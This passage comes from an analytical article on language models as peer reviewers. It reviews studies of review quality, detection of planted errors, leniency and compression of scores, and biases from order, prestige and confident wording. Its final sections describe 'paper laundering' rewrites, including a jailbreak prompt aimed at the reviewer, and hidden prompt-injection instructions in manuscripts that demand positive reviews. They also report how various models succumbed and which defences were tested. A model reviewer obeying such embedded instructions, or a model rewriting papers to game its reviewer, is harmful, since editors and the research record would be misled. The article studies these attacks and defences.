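
Among committee members, 46.6% said the model had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments specific to the pilot, the most common complaint was that the reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. People also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of the field. Kim and colleagues' scientists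 made very similar complaints about minor issues and the model's grasp of the field, although the people, papers and systems were different.

### Model reviews against paid experts

Volunteer reviewers are often rushed, so outperforming them may be a weak test of AI reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) therefore uses human reviews from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. King directs the Harvard institute that runs it. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The study covers 134 human reviews and 124 papers from 2019 to 2026, with papers ranging from mathematical models to purely qualitative research.

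Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it received the manuscript and rapidPeer's instructions to human reviewers, but no tools. In the other, it had web search and a prompt designed for it. GPT-5.5 then compared the model and human reviews overall and in seven areas, such as theory, methods and sources, skipping any that did not apply to a paper.

According to Times Higher Education, the model's review won every overall comparison and had a higher average rating in all seven areas. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing that one in each pair came from a model. They preferred the model's review in 26 of their 30 judgments, as Turner notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026).

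A language model may favour writing that resembles its own, so the researchers used a judge, GPT-5.5, from a different company than the AI reviewer. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, explains that GPT-5.5 saw each pair of reviews in both orders and that a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. GPT-5.5 made its overall comparisons without seeing the manuscript, but when the researchers later supplied it, the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 comparisons. Turner reports that the advantage also remained when the researchers compared reviews of similar length or rewrote the human reviews in the AI reviewer's style.

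These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from style or length alone, but both models may still share a preference about content. If both give higher ratings to reviews that comment on every part of a paper, rewriting a human review that concentrates on one deep problem won't make it comprehensive. The editors' judgments are the best evidence against this explanation, but they cover only ten pairs. The 30 judgments aren't independent, because the editors judged the same pairs, and even if they were, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 95%.

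King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The model made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer. The newer model may be better, and the two studies used different papers. They also judged correctness differently, since Kim and colleagues relied on specialists. Checking a claim against the manuscript can catch a misreading, but not an objection that specialists would reject for reasons the manuscript doesn't mention.

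The study did not test decisions to accept or reject papers. RapidPeer tells its reviewers to be helpful and not to focus on whether a paper suits a journal or meets a particular standard, so even the human reviews were not written for selection. The researchers also did not examine whether papers improved after revision, or what would happen if a whole field relied on such reviews, although they worry that science could become more homogeneous. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, considers the paper "overclaimed" and says the evidence does not support its headline claims. He also describes a concern that, when journals adopt review prompts, the prompts could lock in whatever views dominate a discipline at the time.

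King and Worthington report a smaller study with a result similar to their own. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews came from models. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. By contrast, the *BMJ Open* study by Rajakumar and colleagues had favoured human reviewers, whose points were more detailed and varied than ChatGPT's. The cardiology result makes it less likely that King and Worthington's finding depends on one model judge or one review service, but the two editors' ratings measure how good a review seems, not how many of a paper's errors it catches.

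### Errors with known answers

A judge can choose the better of two reviews even if both missed a false theorem, and the choice will not show that they missed it. If researchers plant errors in a paper, they can count the errors a review misses as well as those it catches. It is also easier to decide whether a review mentions a specific error than whether it is more helpful than another review, so fluent writing has less chance to influence the result.

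Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted contradictions in 257 papers from leading AI conferences. They had a language model map each paper's claims, evidence, methods and theorems, and the links between them. They measured the distance of each item as the number of links between it and the nearest main claim. They then produced 1,164 altered versions of the papers, each with one contradiction, at different distances. A contradiction close to a main claim should be more serious than one in a remote implementation detail.

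The researchers tested several review systems, including their own, in which Claude Sonnet 4 outlines the paper, takes detailed critical notes and then writes the review. With four reviews per paper, at least one of that system's reviews caught the contradiction in over 70% of cases at distance 0, about four times the rate of the next best system. All the systems generally did worse at greater distances. Part of the advantage came from the model, since an older review system also improved considerably when it used Claude Sonnet 4.

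The same system did far worse on real mistakes. In a set of papers withdrawn by their authors because of errors, it raised a problem similar to the one in the withdrawal notice for 26.1% and exactly the same problem for 16.1%. Planted contradictions may be easier to notice because they don't fit the surrounding text. Human raters thought 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences. But the withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, and some notices were too vague to match reliably, so the drop does not reliably measure how much easier planted errors are to find.

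Biswas and colleagues planted five kinds of flaws in papers from the previous AAAI conference. They compared their full system with a single prompt for the same task.

| Kind of flaw | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system did worst on significance, which is consistent with the most common complaint in the survey. The stage devoted to significance had found 53% of the significance flaws, but the system left some of them out of the final review.

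Detection rates depend heavily on which errors the researchers plant. The errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) include the use of "affect" for "effect", which is too minor to justify rejecting a paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak discarded his first set of errors because the models found them too easily, then made harder ones, partly by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the final 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Every system he tested missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. For example, he removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that it was missing.

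Models thus sometimes claim that a paper lacks something it contains, and sometimes fail to notice that something important is missing. The second mistake is a particular problem for a filter, because an author agent could get a paper through by leaving out an awkward detail, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

The most impressive detection rates come from tests on clinical trial papers. Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint by Ruslan Rust's group at the University of Southern California. The group gave 15 models the papers from a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers had found 27% of the planted errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%. The models could have seen material about the 2008 experiment in training, but the best result rose to 99% in a further test on 58 trials published in 2026.

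The computer scientist Nihar Shah points out that the comparison with the human reviewers is somewhat unfair, because a model doesn't stop looking for errors. Nobody told the reviewers in 2008 to list every error, and some may have stopped after finding one that justified rejection. Clinical trials also have well-established standards, such as proper randomisation, that a reviewer can check one by one. High detection rates in clinical trials may not carry over to fields without such standards.

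A benchmark that counts only planted errors also doesn't penalise false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors in Litvak's ten papers but made 512 comments in total, and Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right. Many could be, because the papers also had flaws of their own. Results on naturally occurring errors are mixed too. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that models largely failed to find contradictions that a human had identified in biomedical papers, but GPT-5 found five that the human had missed.

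### Good advice and good selection

The comparisons with human reviewers did not test whether the models could tell a sound paper from one with a false central result. A reviewer may not be able to do this even if it gives every author useful advice. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists judged criticisms rather than verdicts, the AAAI reviews contained no recommendations, and rapidPeer prompts for advice.

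Error detection is more relevant to selection, because a filter can reject any paper in which the reviewer finds a serious error. If a reviewer catches 70% of contradictions in main claims, such a filter will reject 70% of the papers that contain one, so its specificity for this kind of bad paper is 70%. Its sensitivity depends on how often the reviewer reports serious errors in good papers, and counting the planted errors it catches doesn't measure that.

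In the annotation study, about 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect. If every criticism were equally likely to be mistaken, a review with five criticisms would contain at least one mistaken one about 52% of the time. A filter that rejected a paper over any criticism would therefore have a mistaken reason to reject about half of all good papers. It would also reject papers over the correct but minor criticisms that almost every paper attracts. The filter should therefore reject papers only over criticisms serious enough to justify it, but both the scientists and the AAAI respondents complained that the models were poor at judging this.

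## Are the scores too generous, and what besides content sways them?

A filter needs some measure of how much a paper's faults matter, and most designs use the overall score. Scores can be generally too high, too close together, or in the wrong order. These problems need different fixes, and a reviewer's average error alone may not show which of them it has.

Suppose a community has room for two of five papers, and someone knows the score each paper deserves. Three reviewers score the papers, and each reviewer has one of the faults.

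| Paper | Deserved score | Generous reviewer | Compressed reviewer | Misordering reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Scores of 6 or more | A, B | A, B, C, D | A | B, C |
| Top two | A, B | A, B | A, then a tie | C, B |

With a threshold of 6, the generous reviewer admits C and D as well as A and B. If the community instead admits the two highest-ranked papers, the generosity does no harm. Ranking helps less with the compressed reviewer, because B, C and D tie for second place and the community needs some other way to choose among them. The misordering reviewer gives the right set of scores but to the wrong papers, so the best paper stays out under either rule. Subtracting a constant or stretching the scale wouldn't fix this, since neither changes the order.

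### High scores and narrow ranges

*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how models behave as reviewers, collected 11,000 reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. Five models reviewed every paper twice, once with a longer prompt and once with a shorter one. One of them, OpenReviewer, a small model trained on real reviews, also reviewed the papers with its original prompt.

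Human reviewers gave these papers an average score of about 5.4, and their most common score was 6 (28% of ratings). The table shows the same figures for the models, with averages calculated from the published share of reviews at each score.

| Model | Average, longer prompt | Average, shorter prompt | Most common score, longer prompt | Most common score, shorter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReviewer | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6 (30%) | 6 (32%) |
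| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6 (32%) | 7 (34%) |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6 (37%) | 8 (57%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8 (59%) | 8 (93%) |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8 (44%) | 8 (52%) |

With the shorter prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored papers generously and gave 93% of them an 8, so its scores could hardly help anyone choose among them. GPT-5's scores were barely higher than people's with the longer prompt, but about 0.7 points higher with the shorter one. A community that changes its review prompt between rounds could therefore change its admission rate without noticing.

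OpenReviewer came closest to the human spread of scores, but a reviewer that drew its scores at random from past human ones would match that spread perfectly. Żurawicki and colleagues therefore also measured agreement on individual papers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha among human reviewers of the ICLR papers was about 0.34. Adding GPT-5 to the human panels raised it slightly, to 0.36, while adding DeepSeek-V3 lowered it to 0.14.

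They also compared each model's scores under one prompt with its scores under the other. GPT-5's agreement with itself (alpha) was 0.76 on ICLR papers and 0.47 on NeurIPS papers, while the other four models were near zero or below. For DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5, this is partly because the shorter prompt raised nearly all scores, which lowers alpha. OpenReviewer's overall spread of scores hardly changed, so it must have given many individual papers different scores under the two prompts, which is the third fault.

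The models' confidence ratings are little help in deciding which scores a filter should rely on. Human reviewers rated their confidence at 3 or lower out of 5 in 42% of reviews. With the longer prompt, GPT-5 did so in about 3% of reviews and DeepSeek-V3 in 1%.

A larger study, *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025), found greater leniency in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers gave nine of these models the full text of papers with known human scores, drawn from a collection of about 28,000. The models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, missed the human score by 2.1 points on average, and the least accurate, Llama-3.3-70B, by 3.4.

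The models were off by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had scored from 0 to 3, but by only 0.6 to 1.0 on papers scored from 7 to 10. Akella and colleagues take this to mean that the models do a decent job on highly rated papers. But small errors on good papers are poor evidence that a model recognises them, because a reviewer that gave every paper an 8 would show the same pattern, with an error of six points on a paper that deserved a 2 and none on one that deserved an 8.

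The researchers then tried to reduce the leniency by adding instructions on how to use the scale and letting two of the models reason for longer. GPT-OSS-120B's average error fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points on a smaller set of papers, and Qwen3-Next's fell from 2.8 to 1.8. Most of the improvement came on papers with low human scores. The scores remained compressed, however, and the researchers say the change didn't improve the models' alignment with human judgment, so telling models to be stricter can lower their average score without improving how they rank papers.

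### Newer models are often harsher

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, August 2026) compared three recent models on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. ICLR had rejected a third of the papers, accepted a third as posters, and accepted a third as orals, the talks it reserves for a small share of accepted papers. The researchers matched the three groups by topic and removed any sign of the decision from the files. Each model reviewed each paper once, without web search, using ICLR's scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold.

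| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (paper averages) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. Gemini was lenient throughout and gave 16 rejected papers an 8. GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from the human reviewers on rejected papers or posters, but were harsher on orals. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10, though human reviewers gave both.

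The human scores separated orals from posters, but none of the models' scores did. This would matter to a community that wanted to keep only its best work, but the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. The human score for each paper is an average of several reviews, which smooths out individual opinions, while each model gave one score on a coarse scale. ICLR also used the human scores in choosing the orals, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 rarely agreed on which papers to highlight, which suggests that selection for the top tier is partly luck. The published test statistics are also about what a sample of 150 papers would give, not 300, so the study may have been less able to detect a small difference than its stated size implies.

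Current models' scores differed widely on a larger set of papers from the same conference. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, had six models review 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. To study the effect of writing style, they had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in several ways. For rewrites in a style associated with native English speakers, the average scores out of 10 were 3.6 from GPT-5.5, 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.7 from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The open-weight models gave much higher scores, with averages of 6.2 from GLM-4.7, 7.2 from Gemma 3 and 8.0 from Qwen3-VL.

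The researchers set the acceptance threshold at 4.5. At that threshold, a filter using Qwen3-VL would admit nearly everything, and one using GPT-5.5 would probably reject many of the accepted papers. The stricter reviewer is the better choice when good papers are rare. But a new model can require a new threshold even if it comes from the same company. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a reviewing agent built on an earlier GPT model gave ICLR 2026 papers an average score of 7.3, while human reviewers gave an average of 4.3. The later study used a different agent and prompt, so the drop to 3.6 doesn't measure a change in the model alone.

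### Do the scores put papers in the right order?

The AUC is one measure of how well a reviewer orders papers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. A reviewer that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always scores accepted papers higher than rejected ones has an AUC of 1. Adding two points to every score doesn't change the AUC, so it isn't affected by this kind of leniency.

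Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores contain some information about whether a paper was accepted, but not much. Their AUC on the 504 original papers was 0.71. If the scores for accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 65%. That is close to the 66% for one NeurIPS committee judged against another, though the conferences and papers differ. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also converted Claude's scores into probabilities of acceptance, which had an average squared error of 0.215, compared with 0.250 for answering 50% every time.

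Baumann and colleagues found a similar figure using a different method. They took the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 and used labels from detection software to separate the AI-generated ones from the rest. On 8,015 papers that had both kinds, the average score from the AI-generated reviews predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.822 for the human reviews. The people who submitted the AI-generated reviews may have set some of the scores themselves. The area chairs could also read both kinds before deciding, so the human reviews may have predicted decisions better partly because the chairs trusted them more.

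The results are worse when the agents' scores are compared directly with human scores. Baumann and colleagues' reviewing agents had a correlation of only 0.15 with human reviewers, about the same as the open-weight models in the 2025 study. The model of the NeurIPS 2014 scores, in which half of the variation is shared, implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two human reviewers after correcting for how strict each one is. Ranking the papers by the agents' scores would remove the effect of their generosity, but the order would still bear little relation to the human ranking.

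Model scores can also be compared with later citations. Akella and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B's scores had a correlation of 0.21 with citations over five years, while human scores had one of 0.14. But the model's scores tended to be lower for disruptive papers, which later authors cite in place of earlier ones. Their correlation with a measure of disruption was −0.21, compared with −0.09 for human scores. Any paper with five years of citations is also old enough that the model's training data could have included evidence of its influence, so the citation result doesn't show that a model could identify influential papers before anyone had cited them, which is what a filter has to do.

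Scores also vary when the same model reviews the same paper again. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of a paper's scores was typically about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two papers that differ by one point in a single Gemini review may well swap places in the next. Averaging several reviews reduces this noise but doesn't affect a preference that the model shows every time.

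### Which paper comes first, and where a passage stands

A community can avoid the scale by showing the model two papers at a time, asking which is better, and building a ranking from the results. However, the model may favour whichever paper is shown first, or whichever is shown second. Macharla Vasu and colleagues list this positional bias among the known problems of using language models as judges.

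The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a model prefers paper A to paper B 80% of the time when A comes first, but only 40% of the time when A comes second. If the order made no difference, the two figures would be the same. Let *q* be the rate at which the model would prefer A without any bias, and suppose that coming first adds *b* to a paper's chance of winning. Then A wins with probability *q* + *b* when it comes first and *q* − *b* when it comes second, and

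½[(*q* + *b*) + (*q* − *b*)] = *q*.

Here *q* is 60% and *b* is 20 percentage points, so the model prefers A. A designer who had shown the pair only with B first would have concluded the opposite. The effect of order cancels exactly only if coming first helps both papers equally, but even when it doesn't, using both orders prevents a paper from winning every comparison just because of its position.

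A stricter rule, like the one in the rapidPeer comparison, requires a paper to win in both orders. This is safer but leaves more pairs undecided. In the example, if the two comparisons are independent, A wins both 32% of the time, B wins both 12% of the time, and neither wins both the other 56% of the time. Using both orders also doubles the number of judgments, to 9,900 for the 4,950 pairs in a full comparison of 100 papers. A designer can save money by comparing only papers close to the cutoff.

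Order bias would do the most damage in a community where a paper's position in the prompt depended on its status. For example, if the prompt always showed a paper from the record first and a new submission that challenged it second, a bias toward the first paper would protect old work in every round, and a bias toward the second would keep replacing it.

Where a passage appears in a paper can also affect the review. GPT-4 saw only the start of each paper in the 2023 comparison, so a flaw described later couldn't affect its review. Żurawicki and colleagues cut papers off at 50,000 tokens, which usually removes only part of an appendix, but an author agent could still put an awkward result in the part that is removed. Position can matter even in text the model does read. Baumann and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2025), who raised model reviewers' scores by changing characters or swapping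 synonyms in particular regions of a paper.

Averaging over positions is harder here because most passages make sense in only one place. A designer can still move a self-contained passage, such as a statement of limitations, from the end of a paper to the introduction and have the model review both versions. If the score changes, the reviewer is responding to the passage's position as well as its content.

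### Famous authors

A model reviewer may also give a paper a higher score because of who wrote it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite several studies, including Ye and colleagues (2024), that found model reviewers biased by authors' affiliation, seniority or publication history. The newsletter Scalene (2026) describes a more recent experiment, *When AI reviews science*, which tested two model reviewers on ICLR 2025 submissions. It compared treated and control versions to isolate how prestige and the strength of the authors' assertions each affected the scores.

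Anonymous review removes the most obvious cues to an author's identity, which is why Macharla Vasu and colleagues used anonymised papers. Author agents have no university or job title, but they can acquire a reputation if the record shows which agent wrote each accepted paper. A designer can easily hide those names from the reviewer. It's harder to hide a paper's reliance on its author's earlier work, since a long series of citations to the same line of research may reveal who wrote it.

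### Confident wording

Anonymizing a paper doesn't change its writing style. To measure the effect of style, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of the 504 papers. They told it to keep the claims, evidence and structure the same and to change only how certain the writing sounded. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges, such as "appears" or "may", per 1,000 words, and the confident ones 0.8. The six models then reviewed each version separately.

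| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only the confident version accepted | Only the cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

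All six models scored the confident versions significantly higher. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the wording changed the verdict on more than a fifth of the papers. Gemini's verdict changed often in both directions, as expected given how much its scores vary between runs. The verdicts of Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL hardly ever changed, but only because both versions scored far above the threshold. Confident wording would still affect the outcome with these two models if a community ranked the papers instead of using a threshold.

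The effect comes mainly from lower scores for cautious writing. All six models scored the cautious versions significantly lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher. The originals contained 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, so the cautious versions were much further from normal writing than the confident ones were. In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' scores, while removing emphatic words had a smaller effect.

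The reviewer could still judge the data and methods directly, and a filter that relies on the authors' tone instead will reward author agents for overstating their results. Hedging is arguably part of a paper's content, however. A scientist who writes that a result "may" hold claims less than one who writes that it does, and a reviewer might reasonably take the caution as a sign of weak evidence. An automated check of factual consistency did rate the cautious versions as less faithful to the originals than the other versions, but the gap narrowed once the researchers removed the hedges and emphatic words.

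The models were much less sensitive to whether the English seemed native. Claude Opus 5 also produced versions in the vocabulary and phrasing typical of native and non-native academic writers, all in correct English. None of the six models showed a significant preference, and the average scores were nearly identical. To check that the versions differed enough to reveal a bias, the researchers told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. The models may be fairer than people in this respect, since Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers give the same abstract lower ratings when its English seems non-native.

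### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

Baumann and colleagues tested whether a language model could raise a paper's review score by rewriting it. They gave the model the paper's source text and a model's review of it, asked for a rewrite, and sent the result back to the reviewing model. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the changes. The researchers call this "paper laundering", and it cost about 25 cents per paper.

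The researchers tested 60 papers from ICLR 2026 using four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for a total of 24 combinations. Rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which may reflect self-preference, since both rewriters were GPT models.

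An increase of 0.45 is small compared with the differences between reviewers, but it could lift a borderline paper over the threshold. It also reflects more than style. One of the four prompts told the rewriter to jailbreak the reviewer, which is closer to a hidden instruction than to editing. Some edits changed the substance, mostly by adding interpretations that the experiments didn't support. If the reviewer rewarded those additions, it was rewarding false content, which is worse for the research record than a preference for polished prose.

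The rewrites contained more emphatic words, such as "robust" and "strong", but also more hedges. The added hedges seem to conflict with the later experiment, in which cautious versions scored lower. Both results could hold if the rewriter, which had read the review, added hedges where the reviewer had complained of overclaiming. The cautious versions of the 504 papers had hedges throughout, whether or not anyone had objected to the claims.

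*Review Arcade* (2026) reports that automated rewriting with superficial edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers. Some of those scores might have risen on a second review of the unchanged paper, because model scores vary between runs. A higher score also isn't necessarily a mistake if the rewrite made the paper clearer. The study calls for human reviewers to assess both versions of a large number of papers, which would help show whether the rewrites are better.

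Selecting papers by rank partly protects against scores inflated by rewriting. If every author agent rewrote its papers and every score rose by 0.45, the order would stay the same and the same papers would enter the record. But the gains in the experiment depended on the rewriting model, and some scores fell. In a community where only some agents rewrite their papers, or some do it better than others, the ranking would partly reflect how well agents rewrite for the reviewer. A designer can test for this by having a separate model rewrite a sample of submissions without changing their content, then checking whether the reviewer ranks them in the same order.

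## Can authors change a verdict with hidden instructions?

An author agent can raise a paper's score without improving its content or wording by adding text instructing the reviewer what to conclude. Human authors who try this have to hide the text from other people, so they usually set it in white on a white page or in type too small to see. A model still reads it along with the rest of the paper.

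### Why a model may follow the manuscript

A model reviewer receives its prompt and the manuscript as one stream of text. Labels may mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) explains that models can't reliably distinguish instructions from material they are only supposed to process. A sentence in the manuscript addressed to the reviewer can therefore work like part of the prompt. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the command comes through a document rather than from the user.

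The technique is older than its use in papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) traces it to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants later hid instructions in their résumés to influence automated screening.

### The 18 manuscripts of July 2025

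In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions for model reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, where authors post papers, often before peer review. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts, one more than the newspaper had. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, two did both, and three outlined the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

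Lin found no hidden instructions on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but he treats 18 as a lower bound because authors could include an instruction during review and remove it before making the paper public. By November 2026, some papers with hidden instructions had reached journals. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026) reports that a publisher retracted a biomechanics paper that contained one. Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in published research, also found an instruction in a preprint, in tiny type that matched the colour of a graph. The journal version of that paper doesn't contain it, which is the pattern Lin suspected.

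Some authors defended hidden instructions as a trap for reviewers who were breaking a ban on AI. Lin rejects this defence because a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, would trap them just as well, and all 18 manuscripts contained instructions that benefited the author. An author interviewed in APA Blog's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) conceded that, in hindsight, they would have used a neutral instruction to avoid the risk of rejection, but worried that a reviewer would notice an obvious one and work around it.

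### Do the instructions work?

In August 2025, Collu and colleagues tested hidden instructions on 26 papers that ICLR had rejected. They uploaded the papers to ChatGPT by hand, as a hurried reviewer might. They used four review requests written by researchers and repeated each combination ten times. GPT-4o gave the papers an average of 7.93 out of 10 even without a hidden instruction.

The researchers tried the instructions from the arXiv manuscripts on two of the papers and found no measurable effect. In a pilot test of one instruction, one paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 and the other's stayed at 8. GPT-4o's leniency left little room for improvement, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because the researchers' own instructions raised the average for all 26 papers to 9.01 in one version and 9.79 in another. A filter with a threshold of 6 would have admitted most of these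 papers even without hidden instructions. If the filter ranked papers instead, the stronger instruction would move a rejected paper close to the top.

Keuper (2025) seems to disagree about simple instructions. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, he found that they raised acceptance to as much as 100%. But many of the models he tested on ICLR 2024 papers already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time. He tested a wide range of models, and the effect depends heavily on which one writes the review.

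Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measured that difference in *Give a Positive Review Only* (November 2025). They took 100 random submissions to ICLR 2025, added one instruction of each of Lin's four types, and had five models review each version three times. They also tested instructions that a model had refined automatically. Human reviewers had given the papers an average score of 5.12.

| Model | No instruction | Most effective of the four types | Best refined instruction |
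|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |

The last column is slightly inflated because it uses the highest score from several attempts on each paper. Even so, Gemini and DeepSeek gave nearly every paper close to a 10, regardless of what human reviewers thought of it. Without the instructions, their scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.5, so the instructions removed information that a filter could have used. An author also wouldn't need to know which model would review the paper, because instructions refined on one of the three commercial models (GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek) raised the scores from the other two by between 0.15 and 2.78 points.

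### How far do newer models resist?

GPT-5 was the most resistant of the five. A blunt demand for a positive review raised its average by only 0.05 points, though the detailed outline raised it by 1.24. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar partial improvement between two smaller OpenAI models. An instruction aimed at the rating produced a perfect 10 in nearly 57% of GPT-4o-mini's reviews and 30% of GPT-5-mini's. An instruction aimed at the criticisms left only one weakness in up to 81% of GPT-4o-mini's reviews and 30% of GPT-5-mini's.

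In the largest of these tests, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (May 2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues gave 12 models 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without a simple instruction at the start. They hid the instruction with a font that displayed harmless words to human readers, rather than with white or unusually small text. The table shows what share of the papers that scored below 8 without the instruction rose to 8 or more with it.

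| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model's developer mattered more than its age. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the newest of the 12 models and among the easiest to manipulate, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was seven months older and resisted well. The figures slightly overstate the resistance of strict models such as GPT-5.4-mini, which scored almost every paper below 8 and would have had to raise many scores a long way. But its scores rose at all for only 8% to 22% of papers, depending on the conference, and some of those increases may be ordinary variation between runs.

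The main test used only one blunt instruction. In the earlier study, GPT-5 ignored that kind of instruction but still responded to the detailed outline. Low figures in the table therefore show resistance to an obvious command, and a less obvious one might still work.

### Defences and their costs

Zhou and colleagues tested defences on DeepSeek-V3, the model whose scores had risen to 10. The average score for the original papers was 7.06. The simplest defence tells the reviewer to look for manipulative instructions before scoring the paper, ignore them and remain critical. Another uses a separate model to find and remove the instruction before the reviewer sees the paper.

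| Defence, tested on 100 papers | Instructions detected | Average score | Papers scored over 1.5 points too high | Papers scored over 1.5 points too low |
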